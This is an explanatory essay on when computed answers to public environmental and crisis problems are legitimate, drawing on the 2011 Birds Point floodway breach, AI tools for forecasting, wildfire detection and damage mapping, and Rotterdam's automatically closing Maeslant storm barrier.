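# Legitimacy of automated problem-solving in public environmental and crisis decisions

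## What makes a computed answer to a public problem legitimate?

Governments use computers to work on environmental and emergency problems, such as predicting how high a river will rise or where a wildfire will spread, choosing a site for a wind farm, and working out which districts need help first after a storm. Some of the tools are physical models of rivers or the atmosphere. Others are optimisation programs, which search a very large number of possible plans for the one that scores best on some measure. A growing share use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns patterns from past data. Automated problem-solving is a loose name for all of these. Usually a person or committee still makes the final decision, but sometimes the machine acts without any human step.

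Public environmental and crisis decisions tend to leave somebody worse off. A decision is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to acceptance, even from the people who lose by it. This is different from being correct. An official who orders a village to evacuate without the legal power to do so may be right about the fire, but the order is still illegitimate. An elected council that follows the law, listens to everyone and then builds a sea wall in the wrong place has made a legitimate mistake. So the accuracy of a computed answer cannot by itself settle whether the public has to accept it. The other requirements depend largely on which part of the decision the computer made.

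### The four stages of automation

The usual way of dividing up the work comes from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four tasks that people can hand over to a machine: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. An agency can automate each task to a different degree, so no single level describes how automated a system is. A flood-warning service may collect and analyse its data entirely by machine and leave the rest to people. A system that halts trains when it detects an earthquake performs all four tasks itself, because only seconds separate the first tremor from the heavy shaking.

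A prediction ("the river will reach this height on Tuesday") comes out of the analysis stage. A recommendation ("open the gate") is partly in the choosing stage, but a person can still refuse it. A choice commits the authority, and execution carries it out. The step from prediction to recommendation is easy to miss because software often shows both on the same screen. Even a very good forecast of the river's height can't determine whether to open the gate. That also requires a judgment about what matters and how much, so if a program recommends opening the gate, somebody has already built such a judgment into it.

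The choosing stage can also be automated to different degrees. A ten-point scale that grew out of work on undersea vehicles and air traffic control runs from a computer that offers no help, through one that suggests options, to one that acts without informing the human. Three arrangements matter most for public decisions. In decision support, the system informs or recommends and a person decides. In a hybrid decision, a machine proposes an action and a body of people approves it. A pre-authorised action follows automatically once a measured or forecast value, called the trigger, reaches a level that people set in advance.

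Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their colleague Kaber, agreed that models like the four-stage scheme may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real workplaces. This is a serious objection to using the scheme to forecast how people will work with a machine, but a much weaker one to using it as a checklist for finding out who did what. The paper that introduced the scheme also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a person who keeps the choosing stage may choose differently because a machine did the analysing.

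### A floodway on the Mississippi

The Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway is a large area of farmland in south-east Missouri, just across and down the river from the small city of Cairo, Illinois. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* explains that Congress authorised the floodway in 1928 so that, in a bad flood, the Army Corps of Engineers could blow up the levee and flood the farmland to save Cairo. According to *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), an information paper on the floodway's history, the Mississippi River Commission, which governs flood control on the lower river, had wanted to raise Cairo's protection to 70.4 feet on the local gauge as part of an $872 million plan. General Jadwin, the Army's chief engineer, rejected that plan largely because of its cost and submitted a cheaper one that included the floodway.

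In spring 2011 the river rose to its highest level there in more than 70 years. The decision that followed passed through all four stages.

The first was information from river gauges and levee inspections, which is a matter of fact. The second was analysis. On May 2 the National Weather Service forecast a height of 63 feet at Cairo, and R.D. James, a member of the Commission, told Defense Media Network that this forecast made him realise a decision was imminent. A forecast is also a matter of fact, because the river's height will eventually show whether it was right. The same goes for the other estimates the decision needed: how likely the levees at Cairo were to fail at that height, how far an opening would lower the water, and how long the fields would stay flooded. Evidence is the right way to settle all of these questions, though experts can disagree about them, even afterwards. Most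 accounts put the floodway at 130,000 acres, for example, while the US Geological Survey's *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway Activated* gives 200,000.

The third stage was the choice between protecting Cairo, an impoverished, majority-black city of 2,800 people, and protecting farmland. About 50 families lived on the farmland, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Flood of 2011 anniversary*. Three officials could accept all the engineers' numbers and still disagree. The first might think that the survival of a city outweighs any amount of crops. The second might think that the state may not deliberately wreck fifty households to spare other people a natural flood. The third might want to add up the damage in dollars and choose the smaller total, but that method is not neutral, because houses in a poor city are cheap and good farmland is expensive. Measurements cannot settle which official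 is right, and an optimisation program could pick an option only after someone had decided which official's standard it should apply.

Major General Michael Walsh, the Commission's president, made the choice. Shortly after 10 p.m. on May 2 the Corps set off the first explosives, and Walsh said in a statement that he had to use everything available to prevent a worse catastrophe (St. Louis Public Radio, 2011). This was the fourth stage, execution. Whether the charges go off and how wide a gap they make are again questions of fact. The river near Cairo dropped by almost half a foot in the first hour. Execution also makes a choice very hard to reverse. Nearly six weeks later much of the land was still under water, and scouring and sand had ruined fields elsewhere in the floodway (St. Louis Public Radio, *Will record flood of '11 lead to changes in Mississippi River management*). When choice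 and execution are separate, people have time to object between them. Missouri's attorney general went as far as the US Supreme Court to try to stop the breach. If the Corps had wired the explosives to go off when the river gauge reached a certain height, every objection would have had to come before the flood.

Congress had arguably made the choice already, in 1928, which would mean that Walsh only had to carry it out. ProPublica's reconstruction faults the Corps for waiting several critical days before following its emergency plan, a delay that cost millions in avoidable damage. But a rule fixed in advance preserves both its makers' judgement of what matters and the facts of their day, which go out of date. Cairo had more than 15,000 inhabitants when the engineers drew up the floodway, over five times as many as in 2011. The criticism of the delay is strong as a point about damage, but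 weaker as an argument that the Commission had nothing left to decide.

### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

The legitimacy of the breach involves both a normative question, whether the decision had a rightful claim to acceptance, including from the fifty families, and a question of perception, how many people believed that it did. Surveys can measure only perception, which can differ from the normative answer in either direction. Landowners may be furious about a rightful decision, and a town may be content with a flood map that the agency has secretly falsified.

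Many writers on AI use the word in the second sense only. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows the political theorist David Beetham and means by legitimacy a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. His main argument is that good performance does not produce this belief. People ask whether a system is accurate, but they also ask by what right someone set its objectives, and whether they can challenge the result. A system that gives no reasons will look arbitrary to them even when its answers are correct. (Abiri does not demand an explanation for every single output. Where that is impossible he would accept published principles, short letters of reasons for the weightier decisions, and a reliable way to get a second look.)

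His main example is social media, where companies gave far more people the means to speak and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. The comparison with a river commission is loose, because a commission acts under a statute and answers to a government. But in any public body, whether a forecast was right is still a separate question from who had the authority to act on it.

Officials have good reason to care about perceived legitimacy, since an evacuation order works only if people obey it. But perceived legitimacy is a poor standard by itself, because if belief were all that counted, a successful advertising campaign could make a bad model legitimate. It is safer to use "legitimacy" for the normative question and "perceived legitimacy" for what people think.

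Legitimacy also differs from fairness between groups, which is the more familiar worry about algorithms. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes legitimacy as the question of whether it is fair to deploy a system at all in a given situation. Even if a flood model made equally large errors in rich and poor districts, that would not show that it should be allowed to decide which district to flood.

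### Input, throughput and output

To explain what, beyond accuracy, makes a decision legitimate, political scientists have mostly used a scheme they built for the European Union, whose institutions also make binding decisions at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf proposed two sources of legitimacy in 1970, and Vivien Schmidt added a third in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013).

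Input legitimacy comes from the affected people having a say, mainly through elections and other forms of participation. A coastal town has it when residents can debate and vote on whether to build a sea wall or move inland. Output legitimacy comes from a policy's success in solving the problem. The fall of the river at Cairo is an example. The Corps also claims that the breach prevented billions of dollars in damage, which would be another example if true. Throughput legitimacy comes from the process between participation and results. Schmidt judges it by whether that process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to people with an interest in the matter. A planning agency has it when it publishes the model behind its choice of a wind-farm site, replies to objections, and names the person responsible. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), Schmidt uses plainer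 terms, calling input legitimacy "political", throughput legitimacy "procedural" and output legitimacy "performance" legitimacy.

The parts of throughput can conflict. R.D. James, whose family's land lay inside the floodway, sat with Walsh through the day of the decision. Someone worried about bias would want him out of the room, but his presence would reassure someone worried about inclusiveness, because it meant that at least one person there knew the farmers by name.

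Schmidt's most useful claim is about how input, output and throughput legitimacy interact. Input and output can partly make up for each other, so people may forgive a mediocre policy they chose themselves, or a remote authority that gets good results. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) describes throughput as indispensable but no substitute for the other two. A careful procedure is unlikely to persuade the public to accept a bad result or the lack of a say, but an incompetent, corrupt or biased one damages trust even when the result is good. Much of this is a claim about how the public reacts, and so about perceived legitimacy. It seems plausible as a normative claim too, since people who lose out when officials rig the process still have a complaint even if the outcome happens to be good.

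People usually defend a computed answer by its output: the forecast is better, or the plan protects more houses for the same money. The computation adds nothing to input unless somebody asked the affected people what the program should aim for. It could either improve or weaken throughput. A written rule that anyone can inspect and rerun may well be more open than a general's judgement, but a model that nobody outside the supplier's office can examine is clearly less so. If Schmidt is right, excellent results from a secret model will not protect an agency's legitimacy when people start asking about the process.

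### Emergencies, crises and slow planning

Consultation and checking a model both take time, and how much of either an authority can do depends on the kind of problem it faces.

In slow environmental planning, such as siting a reservoir, an authority may have years to collect data, hold hearings, prepare an environmental assessment (the study of a project's effects that it must consider before approving the project) and defend the result in court. Emergencies and crises both demand immediate action. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, defines an emergency as an imminent and serious situation of a kind that recurs with some regularity, so that professionals can prepare for it. It defines a crisis as a situation in which people perceive a severe threat to a society's basic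 values or functioning and must respond under deep uncertainty, where nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on what will happen. SAPEA uses the two words flexibly after defining them, but the difference matters for automation. Before an emergency there is time to argue about values, so a city can decide in a calm year which roads it will close and whom it will move first, and leave only questions of fact to the machine. In a crisis, the aims themselves are in dispute or change from one week to the next.

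Planning theorists call a problem wicked when people disagree about what the problem is, so that no test can show it has been solved, and when each attempt at a solution changes the situation for the next. Adapting a city to a warmer climate is a standard case. A problem is super-wicked when, in addition, time is running out, no central authority controls the response, the people seeking a solution also help cause the problem, and they keep pushing the burden into the future. Climate change as a whole fits this description.

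Authorities usually take longer over decisions that reach further into the future. In a crisis they have to make even these decisions quickly, because waiting for better information also harms people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed schools and borders within days, with effects they understood poorly. When Russian gas supplies fell after the invasion of Ukraine, some European countries turned back to coal despite their emissions targets. After an earthquake, a city may hurriedly rebuild what stood there before, including whatever made it dangerous. People deciding under such pressure tend to concentrate on immediate problems and lose sight of who will bear the consequences and what will happen in ten years.

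Fast automated systems look most attractive in a crisis, but SAPEA observes that crisis response also needs high levels of legitimacy and trust. Its review concludes that AI does well at standardised, data-heavy tasks in frequent disasters such as floods and wildfires, but is not yet well suited to situations that are new, lack suitable training data, or involve moral choices and trade-offs. Part of that judgement will become outdated, because better systems may cope better with new situations, but the difficulty with trade-offs is less a matter of capability. Even if a program could foresee every consequence of opening a floodway, the question that divided the three officials would still need an answer.

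The response to the 2011 flood was partly planned and partly new. The Corps had held a plan for that stretch of river for more than eighty years, but General Walsh had to operate all three floodways in the river system at once, which nobody had done before, according to ENR's profile *Michael Walsh*.

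## What do governments now use computing for in environmental and crisis decisions?

How much a computer can help an official depends a good deal on how much time the official has. Planners choosing land for wind turbines have years, forecasters tracking a storm have days, and people waiting for the first report of a wildfire may have minutes. After a disaster, relief teams urgently need to find out what is still standing. Public bodies and the charities that work with them use computers in all these situations, but some of the systems are still research projects, and much of the praise for the others comes from the companies that built them.

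### Years: risk indices and wind turbines

A risk index scores every district by how badly disasters are likely to hurt it. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) National Risk Index combines estimated losses from natural hazards with measures of social vulnerability and community resilience, according to *Before Disaster Strikes*, a post on a software company's blog (Smith, 2026). Local planners can use the scores to help decide where to improve drainage or which residents will need transport in an evacuation. They also have to draw on their own local knowledge, because even a good model can miss a culvert that regularly backs up.

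A vulnerability index cannot be checked against a measurement the way a forecast of a river's level can. SAPEA illustrates the problem with a 2025 study by Savelberg and colleagues, who used two methods to score the vulnerability of communes in Burkina Faso from the same datasets. One was INFORM, an index whose designers use theory and earlier research to decide which measurements matter and how to combine them. The other was principal component analysis, an old statistical technique that finds measurements that rise and fall together and builds the score from those patterns. Many of the communes that scored as most vulnerable under INFORM scored as least vulnerable under principal component analysis, and vice versa.

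If poverty, bad roads and illiteracy nearly always occur in the same places, INFORM may count one hardship three times, whereas the statistical method accounts for the overlap. The statistical method can also use far more datasets than INFORM, which can use ten to twenty at most. But it is slow, it could not track changes over time in Burkina Faso, and an official would struggle to explain to a mayor why his commune had dropped down the list. An aid agency that funds the communes at the top of the list therefore makes a major decision when it chooses a method, and it cannot check afterwards which ranking was right.

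Choosing land for wind turbines is also slow work. WindGISKI was a three-year German research project on using AI to find suitable sites. The researchers divided Germany into roughly 140 million tiles of 50 by 50 metres and trained an AI to rate them, according to the University of Oldenburg, one of the eight partners. The ratings are part of a geographic information system, software that overlays different maps of the same area, so a planner would get a map of promising areas. The project also aimed to work out what is holding up wind power elsewhere and how to overcome it, according to Visit Hannover's *Expanding Wind Energy Faster with AI Technology*.

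WindGISKI counts as a pilot, because the tool was a demo version when the partners presented their results in Hanover in October 2024. Planning authorities still designate the land. L3S, a research centre in Hanover, lists the project's aims as automating the search and improving both the quantity and the quality of the designated areas, so that Germany can build significantly more wind power. It isn't obvious that finding land is the bottleneck. Petrovic, at the University of Augsburg, cites a calculation that Germany has enough land for wind and solar power. The limits on designating sites are how authorities interpret the law and how political actors balance competing interests. If so, a better map would help less than the project hoped, and the project's second purpose may prove more useful.

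The German Environment Agency has a more modest tool for the same industry, a program built by its AI lab that finds existing turbines in satellite images. The program improves on registers kept by hand, according to the agency's entry for IRCAI (2025), an AI research centre that works under UNESCO. Anyone can check the program's results by visiting a site, but a visit can't show whether a turbine should be there.

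### Days: weather and floods

A conventional weather model uses the equations of physics to calculate from the latest observations what the air will do next. An AI weather model starts with much the same observations but bases its forecast on what it has learned from decades of records about how weather tends to change. Governments rely on national weather and water services for authoritative forecasts and warnings, according to *AI in Disaster Resilience*, published by the World Meteorological Organization, to which those services belong. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration uses AI-driven models to give its forecasters faster guidance, Smith reports. Local officials then decide whether to open shelters, move equipment or warn residents.

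Weather forecasting has the best evidence of any of these uses, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. SAPEA reports that AI models have outperformed the best conventional models at forecasting global weather, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. It classes weather forecasting and satellite image analysis as established uses of AI.

Flood forecasting depends more on local conditions than weather forecasting does. A system that works well in one river basin may fail in the next, where the ground drains differently or the authorities have fewer gauges or shorter records. This is partly why SAPEA declined to publish general maturity scores for AI tools. Past records can also become unreliable. If a town paves over the fields upstream, the same rain will produce a higher river, and a program trained on the earlier records will forecast too low. Climate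 change makes past records less reliable everywhere at once. The records also contain few of the floods that matter most, because those are the rarest. SAPEA advises running AI models alongside traditional ones, which are often better at forecasting conditions nobody has recorded, and comparing the results.

A better forecast saves lives only if the warning reaches people who believe it and have somewhere to go. Ministers of the G20 (2025), a group of large economies, backed early-warning systems that combine AI with traditional and community-based methods to reach every person at risk, but admitted that many remote areas still lack a connection. Some agencies have arranged for money or help to go out automatically when a forecast crosses a set threshold. Usually, though, a person decides how to respond to a forecast, so it is hard to say how many lives the AI saved and how many the person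 did.

### Minutes: fires and radio traffic

US wildfire agencies use AI to look for fires. The programs analyze camera images and satellite data and send an alert when something looks like fire, and fire officials decide what to send. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) reports that such tools now help agencies in western states detect fires and deploy crews sooner. Jason Fallon, the division chief for wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that AI is "ingrained" in monitoring, detection and information sharing across the country. Fallon uses AI rather than selling it, which makes his account more credible than a vendor's, but it is still an official's impression and not a measurement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned that AI can supply inaccurate information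 and that scarce data on rare events limits its forecasts of extreme fires.

Much of a detection program's work is discarding data. Fallon said that AI helps his staff "separate noise from reality" in satellite data. This helps people who have too many images to look at, but a wrongly dismissed image would be the hardest mistake to notice, since people have little reason to go back to images the program has dismissed.

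In much of the United States, the first report of a new fire still comes over analogue radio, through static and engine noise. Volunteers for Watch Duty, a non-profit wildfire app run by active and retired firefighters, dispatchers and other first responders, listen to up to 20 radio feeds. A team from Google spent six months with them and used more than 20,000 hours of old recordings to build a transcription tool on Gemini, Google's AI model. According to Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026), the tool turns radio traffic into searchable text and flags a possible new fire in under 30 seconds. A volunteer then verifies the report and decides whether to alert the public. When the Railroad Fire broke out at night in Washington state in July 2026, the tool flagged the first emergency dispatch, and Watch Duty sent its first overnight Critical Alert,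 which gets through even when a phone is silenced.

The tool is in daily use, but all the evidence for it comes from its developer. Google reports that the tool cut the word error rate on poor audio from 38% to 22.34%, that it transcribes more than 200 hours of speech a day from about 400 feeds, and that volunteers' satisfaction with their transcription tools rose from 35.3% to 92.3%. An error rate of 22% means more than one mistake for every five words. Such a transcript may be good enough to reveal that a fire has started but much less reliable for a house number. These figures don't show how many fires the tool missed or how often it raised a false alarm, and one successful night doesn't show how long a volunteer would have taken to hear the same call. Google also has a stake as a donor, having given Watch Duty $2 million and $300,000 in computing credits in 2024.

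Watch Duty is run by a charity, not a government, so it can warn people but can't order them to leave. By 2025 its audience had grown to more than 16 million, and Google has shown its information next to official guidance during large fires. Warnings on that scale shape evacuations, even though the people who send them don't answer to voters.

### The aftermath: damage maps

After a flood or fire, relief teams need to know which buildings are damaged, but the roads may be impassable. Damage-mapping tools work from satellite images, often one from before the disaster and one from after. Typically, people label a sample of buildings as damaged or intact, and the program learns from these labels to rate the other buildings in the area. Aid agencies and civil protection authorities can use the resulting map to decide where to send teams first. Two examples are Microsoft's HASTE and the UN World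 Food Programme's SKAI.

The independent evidence concerns damage assessment in general more than either tool. SAPEA concludes that AI can be effective at assessing damage from satellite images, and fast enough to follow damage to infrastructure almost as it happens. But it chose to review tasks and principles because any list of products would soon be out of date, so its conclusion doesn't show how well HASTE or SKAI works. Microsoft sells software and the World Food Programme delivers food, so they have different reasons to care whether a map is right, but a report by either on its own tool would not be independent.

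A quick map can also leave out what relief teams need to know. A satellite image may show how far a flood has spread but not how many people there lack safe drinking water. A roof may look sound from above while the ground floor is full of mud. Relief teams find this out by going there, and an agency learns how good its map was only if somebody compares it with their findings. SAPEA suggests that this often doesn't happen. It lists satellite damage assessment among the crisis tools that don't yet fully meet the European Union AI Act's standards for high-risk systems, and the gaps it identifies across such tools include poorly documented training data and a lack of monitoring after deployment.

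Civil protection services still mostly look at raw drone photographs and video themselves, even though these images are well suited to software that picks out damage or victims.

### Which tasks suit AI

The successful uses support SAPEA's view that AI suits frequent, data-rich disasters. These systems learn from examples, and in most of the uses someone can eventually check the answer. Crises are rare by definition, so they provide few examples, and the response to one may change the data for the next.

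This is dangerous because a model can meet conditions unlike its training data without any sign that it has done so. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. SAPEA notes that current AI models can struggle with calibration and tend towards overconfidence, especially when conditions have changed since their training. An official who sees "95% certain" may therefore be relying on a figure that was accurate for last decade's storms but no longer is. Researchers have had some success at predicting rare tropical cyclones of a kind missing from the training data. That is encouraging for other extreme weather, but it gives little reason to expect similar success with a pandemic or a war.

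AI does less well with messy human information. It can collect reports from social media faster than analysts can, but it is worse than people at judging whether a source is reliable or spotting that a rumour is part of a disinformation campaign. Official documents are almost as messy. SAPEA quotes a study by Finn and Oreglia that called humanitarian situation reports "fundamentally confused".

The evidence is thinnest for the uses of AI that come closest to making the decision. Optimisation programs can work out where to put relief centres while balancing several aims and constraints. Agencies increasingly turn to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for quick advice, but SAPEA found so little research on their use in crises that it had to draw on findings from other fields. These models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. They also tend to offer a narrow range of answers,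 which is a weakness in crisis planning because unusual and extreme scenarios are often the ones planners need to consider. This part of the review will date fastest because language models change so quickly.

A small group wrote the review in under six months, compared with SAPEA's usual nine to twelve. The group ran no tests and relied on published studies, some of which presumably came from people who built the systems. But its members had no product of their own to defend, and their findings are more specific than most about what kind of task AI suits and why, so an agency can compare them with its own task.

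### Where not to use AI

SAPEA considers AI inadequate for moral trade-offs, crises without precedent, any situation that depends on local context and culture, and building trust. Governments need trust, for example, when one has to persuade another to send its fire crews abroad in a bad summer.

SAPEA borrows a method for deciding when to use automated systems from research on human control of machines. Designers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car can operate, such as dry motorways in daylight. An agency can similarly write down both what a system is able to do and what it morally ought to do, and use it only for tasks that meet both conditions. For example, an agency could decide beforehand that a program shouldn't pick which neighbourhood gets the last helicopter, even if it is able to.

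The same review credits optimisation programs with handling trade-offs between several objectives, yet lists trade-offs among the things to keep away from AI. These claims are consistent if the first is about calculating trade-offs and the second is about deciding them. A program can calculate, probably better than a tired official could, that moving a relief centre ten kilometres north would cut the average journey by an hour but leave one valley without help for a day. Someone still has to decide whether the shorter journeys justify leaving the valley without help for that long. SAPEA says a person should decide because values of this kind are hard to put into a formula and it is doubtful that AI has any mandate to make such decisions.

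The argument from local knowledge is weaker. Fallon told Falconer that a model might lack the information that residents at the end of a road have no vehicles and will need help to get out. "It only knows what we can provide to it," he said. But a county could keep a list of households without cars and give it to the model. Better records would reduce this limitation, though residents would lose some privacy. Some local knowledge will never get into a database, such as which farmer refuses to leave without his horses. It is unclear how much local knowledge is of this kind, and agencies will find out only by trying to collect the rest.

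### Gathering, analysing and choosing

Nearly everything above belongs to the first two of the four stages of automation, in which AI gathers and analyses information and a person makes the choice. SAPEA's review describes the essential feature of AI in crises as improving situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what is going on around them, and cites a 2024 paper by Tina Comes. Comes also chaired the group that wrote the review, so the paper adds little independent support.

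*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of what scientists hope to do with AI than of what government agencies do now. It surveys more than 8,500 publications and sorts the uses of AI into collecting data, predicting, and assisting decisions. But it covers AI as a research method and deliberately leaves out direct application by governments. Google DeepMind, an AI company, paid for part of the work.

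On 10 November 2026, the science academies of the G20 countries published a joint statement on technology and natural disasters, which their governments were to receive before the G20 summit in Miami that December. Its five recommendations, listed in the Royal Society of Canada's *RSC Endorses Science20 Call to Strengthen Disaster Resilience Through Technology* (2026), are that countries collect better data on risk, share data and technology fairly and safely, build local skills, strengthen human decision-making where technology is in use, and work together across borders. The academies say technology should "enhance rather than replace human expertise", as IT-Online's *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience* (2026) reports. Veja's *Academias de Ciências do G20 assinam documento conjunto* describes them as asking governments to keep emergency decisions a human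 responsibility. Such statements have no legal force and, according to the National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues*, are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The academies also listed technologies that they consider mature and already in use in several regions. JC's *IA pode ajudar a responder desastres naturais, dizem cientistas ao G20* (2026) quotes the list: forecasting and monitoring floods, taking images by drone and detecting wildfires, responding to cyclones, warning of tsunamis, and coordinating humanitarian aid. Most of these uses involve gathering and analysing information. Coordinating aid comes closer to choosing, since someone has to be helped first. The list fits the pattern fairly well, and it is better evidence of what agencies do than the recommendation about human expertise, which expresses what the academies want.

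The academies want countries to collect more data on housing, transport and vulnerable people. The German academy Leopoldina's summary, *Managing natural disasters through international cooperation* (2026), adds that the data should stay available when power and networks fail. If governments follow this advice, they will weaken one of the practical arguments for keeping people in charge, because machines will have more of the information that only local officials have now.

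Some systems are already used close to the final decision. SAPEA mentions AI that helps handle emergency medical calls, and the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk any system that dispatches emergency services or prioritizes them. European lawmakers evidently thought such systems might strongly influence who gets an ambulance first.

Wildfire research is moving in the same direction. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues are working on how to assign crews when several fires burn at once and there are too few crews to fight them all. Their method predicts how each fire will develop under different amounts of firefighting, up to two weeks ahead, and a mathematical model then recommends where to send the crews. AI would then be recommending actions as well as providing analysis. The work had not been peer reviewed when Falconer wrote about it in September 2026. Fallon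 thought it had potential but said of its usefulness, "I don't think we know yet to what degree". He also insisted that fire officials remain "in control of directing the strategy and action". His statement supports the pattern, but only weakly, because an official would probably say the same thing in an agency where everybody accepted the computer's suggestions.

Cities are the clearest exception. In November 2026 the United Nations published guidance on AI for city governments. IT-Online's *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026) reports that in city halls around the world algorithms already "select roads to repair" and software "drives administrative decisions". The guidance tells cities to keep public decisions under meaningful human control, and adds that deciding not to use an AI system can be a responsible outcome. Road repair is not a crisis, but choosing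 which roads to repair means leaving others in disrepair. An algorithm supports that decision when an engineer reviews its list and sometimes changes the order. If the list is signed without review and sent to the contractor, the algorithm has made the choice, even if the city calls it decision support.

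## When does a government let a machine act without asking anyone?

General Walsh had to give the order to blow up the levee at Birds Point. Near Rotterdam, a computer closes a major shipping channel when it forecasts that the water will rise too high, and the Dutch government does not require an official to approve each closure.

In a pre-authorised action, people choose the response months or years earlier, and the machine carries it out without asking anyone when the forecast reaches the trigger. This is true only if the response is fixed, because a machine that could pick from several responses at that point would be making part of the choice itself.

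### Reasons to decide in advance

One reason is lack of time. An earthquake leaves only seconds, and a flash flood or a breaking levee little longer.

Another reason is that people want to take the decision out of politics. An official may hesitate to declare a famine because it would embarrass the government, and donors may give more to a disaster that is in the news. A threshold published beforehand is harder to change for such reasons, and it spares exhausted officials from deciding mid-disaster whom to help first.

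The need for speed is a strong argument for letting a machine act without asking anyone, but it applies to few decisions. The argument that automation keeps politics out could apply to almost any decision, but it is weaker because people still make political choices earlier, when they choose the data, formula and threshold that determine who gets help. If nobody can inspect the AI model that produces the forecast, the automated process is closed to scrutiny, like the one it replaced.

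A rule written in a calm year may reflect different values from those officials would apply under pressure. Persson and Tinghög (2023) found that time pressure makes people favour equal solutions over efficient ones. It isn't obvious which preference should guide the decision, since the officials who wrote the rule had longer to think but those on duty know what has happened.

### The Maeslant barrier

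The Maeslant barrier stands in the Nieuwe Waterweg, the channel that connects the port of Rotterdam with the North Sea. Large parts of the city lie below sea level, but a permanent dam would have shut the port. Engineers therefore built two movable gates, each 210 metres wide, which rest in docks on the banks until a storm comes. The gates then float into the channel, fill with water and sink to the bottom.

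The trigger is a forecast of more than 3 metres near Rotterdam or more than 2.9 metres near the city of Dordrecht, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by the national agency that runs it. (The Dutch measure these heights from a reference level close to average sea level.)

These numbers balance competing interests. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) explains that an unnecessary closure would cost millions of guilders in lost shipping. A closed barrier also holds back the Rhine, which could flood Rotterdam from the land side. A lower trigger would keep more high water out of the city but stop ships more often. When the barrier turned out to be less reliable than planned, Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* examined whether lowering the trigger to 2.80 metres could compensate.

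The computer that orders the closure is called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", but it acts on its own conclusion. Chaudron and colleagues give human error as the reason. Forecasters usually see a storm surge coming many hours ahead, so people would have time to decide. But the barrier had to be as reliable as a dike, and the designers estimated that people would fail about once in 1,000 times at a task as complex as deciding on a closure and carrying it out. They required BOS to fail less than once in 10,000 times when closing the barrier and less than once in 100,000 when opening it. The limit for opening is stricter because river water building up behind the gates could destroy the barrier.

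To reach this standard, the builders used formal methods, which describe a program in mathematical language so that engineers can check the description for gaps and contradictions. They used a language called Promela to describe how processes that run at the same time exchange messages. A tool called Spin then searched for problems such as deadlock, in which two processes wait for each other for ever, and found significant errors in early designs. They used another language, Z, to describe what each function should do. The tool for Z caught simple inconsistencies, but people had to search by hand for situations that the description had left out.

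The BOS project produced 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of program code. Chaudron and colleagues admit that the team did not completely prove any of the code correct. Two of the three authors worked for the company that built BOS, so this admission is more credible than a claim of success would have been. Most of the benefit came from giving designers, programmers and testers the same exact description to work from.

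Later projects examined the software that moves the barrier. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes the component responsible for every movement except pushing and pulling the barrier. *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software* (Visscher) models the program that controls the barrier's arms and checks 17 properties, including how it behaves when sensors fail. Visscher left out a few situations because the number of possible states grew too large. These checks can show that the gates move as their designers intended, but not that 3 metres is the right level or that the forecast is correct.

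### One failure in a thousand, or in nine?

The barrier as a whole was supposed to fail to close at most once in 1,000 times, a looser target than its software had, presumably because pumps and gates can fail too. By 2006 a legally required safety assessment had found that it missed this target. In February, a member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament said the real figure was 1 in 9, which was not the ministry's figure, and asked for an emergency debate (Tweede Kamer, *Regeling van werkzaamheden*, 2006). In October, *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006), a study for Rijkswaterstaat, put the achievable rate at 1 in 100 after the agency finished a set of improvements. An outside review had judged this realistic. The barrier also missed its target for reopening, at most one failure in 10,000.

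Even 1 in 100 is ten times the human error rate that had justified using a computer. People might not have done better, because they would have relied on the same pumps and gates and made their own mistakes. But the comparison between a fallible person and a dependable computer had left out other possible causes of failure.

Assessments of the dikes behind the barrier had relied on the promised failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Bijl calculated that a rate of 1 in 100 raised the water levels used in those assessments by up to about 20 centimetres along the channel to Rotterdam. At 1 in 50, the increase would be almost 40 centimetres. Some dikes previously assessed as high enough might no longer be.

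### The closure of December 2023

Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman write in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that for 26 years the barrier closed only for tests or when its operators intervened. It first closed automatically at the normal trigger during Storm Pia. The official report on the storm, *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), describes the sequence of events.

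At about 1 a.m. on 21 December, BOS paged the operational team. Two hours later the crews were in place, and the closure was expected at 8.10 p.m. The port received an early warning just after noon and a request to stop shipping at 4.30 p.m., and the signals at the barrier turned red at 6.30. The gates floated out at 8.10, as planned, and were on the bottom by about 9.30. By 2 a.m. the next morning, the river was higher than the sea. The gates were afloat again at about 4 a.m., and ships could pass an hour later.

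BOS controlled the whole closure. The crews' job was to watch and to step in if it broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but neither happened. They were paged 19 hours before the closure, so an official would easily have had time to approve the closure.

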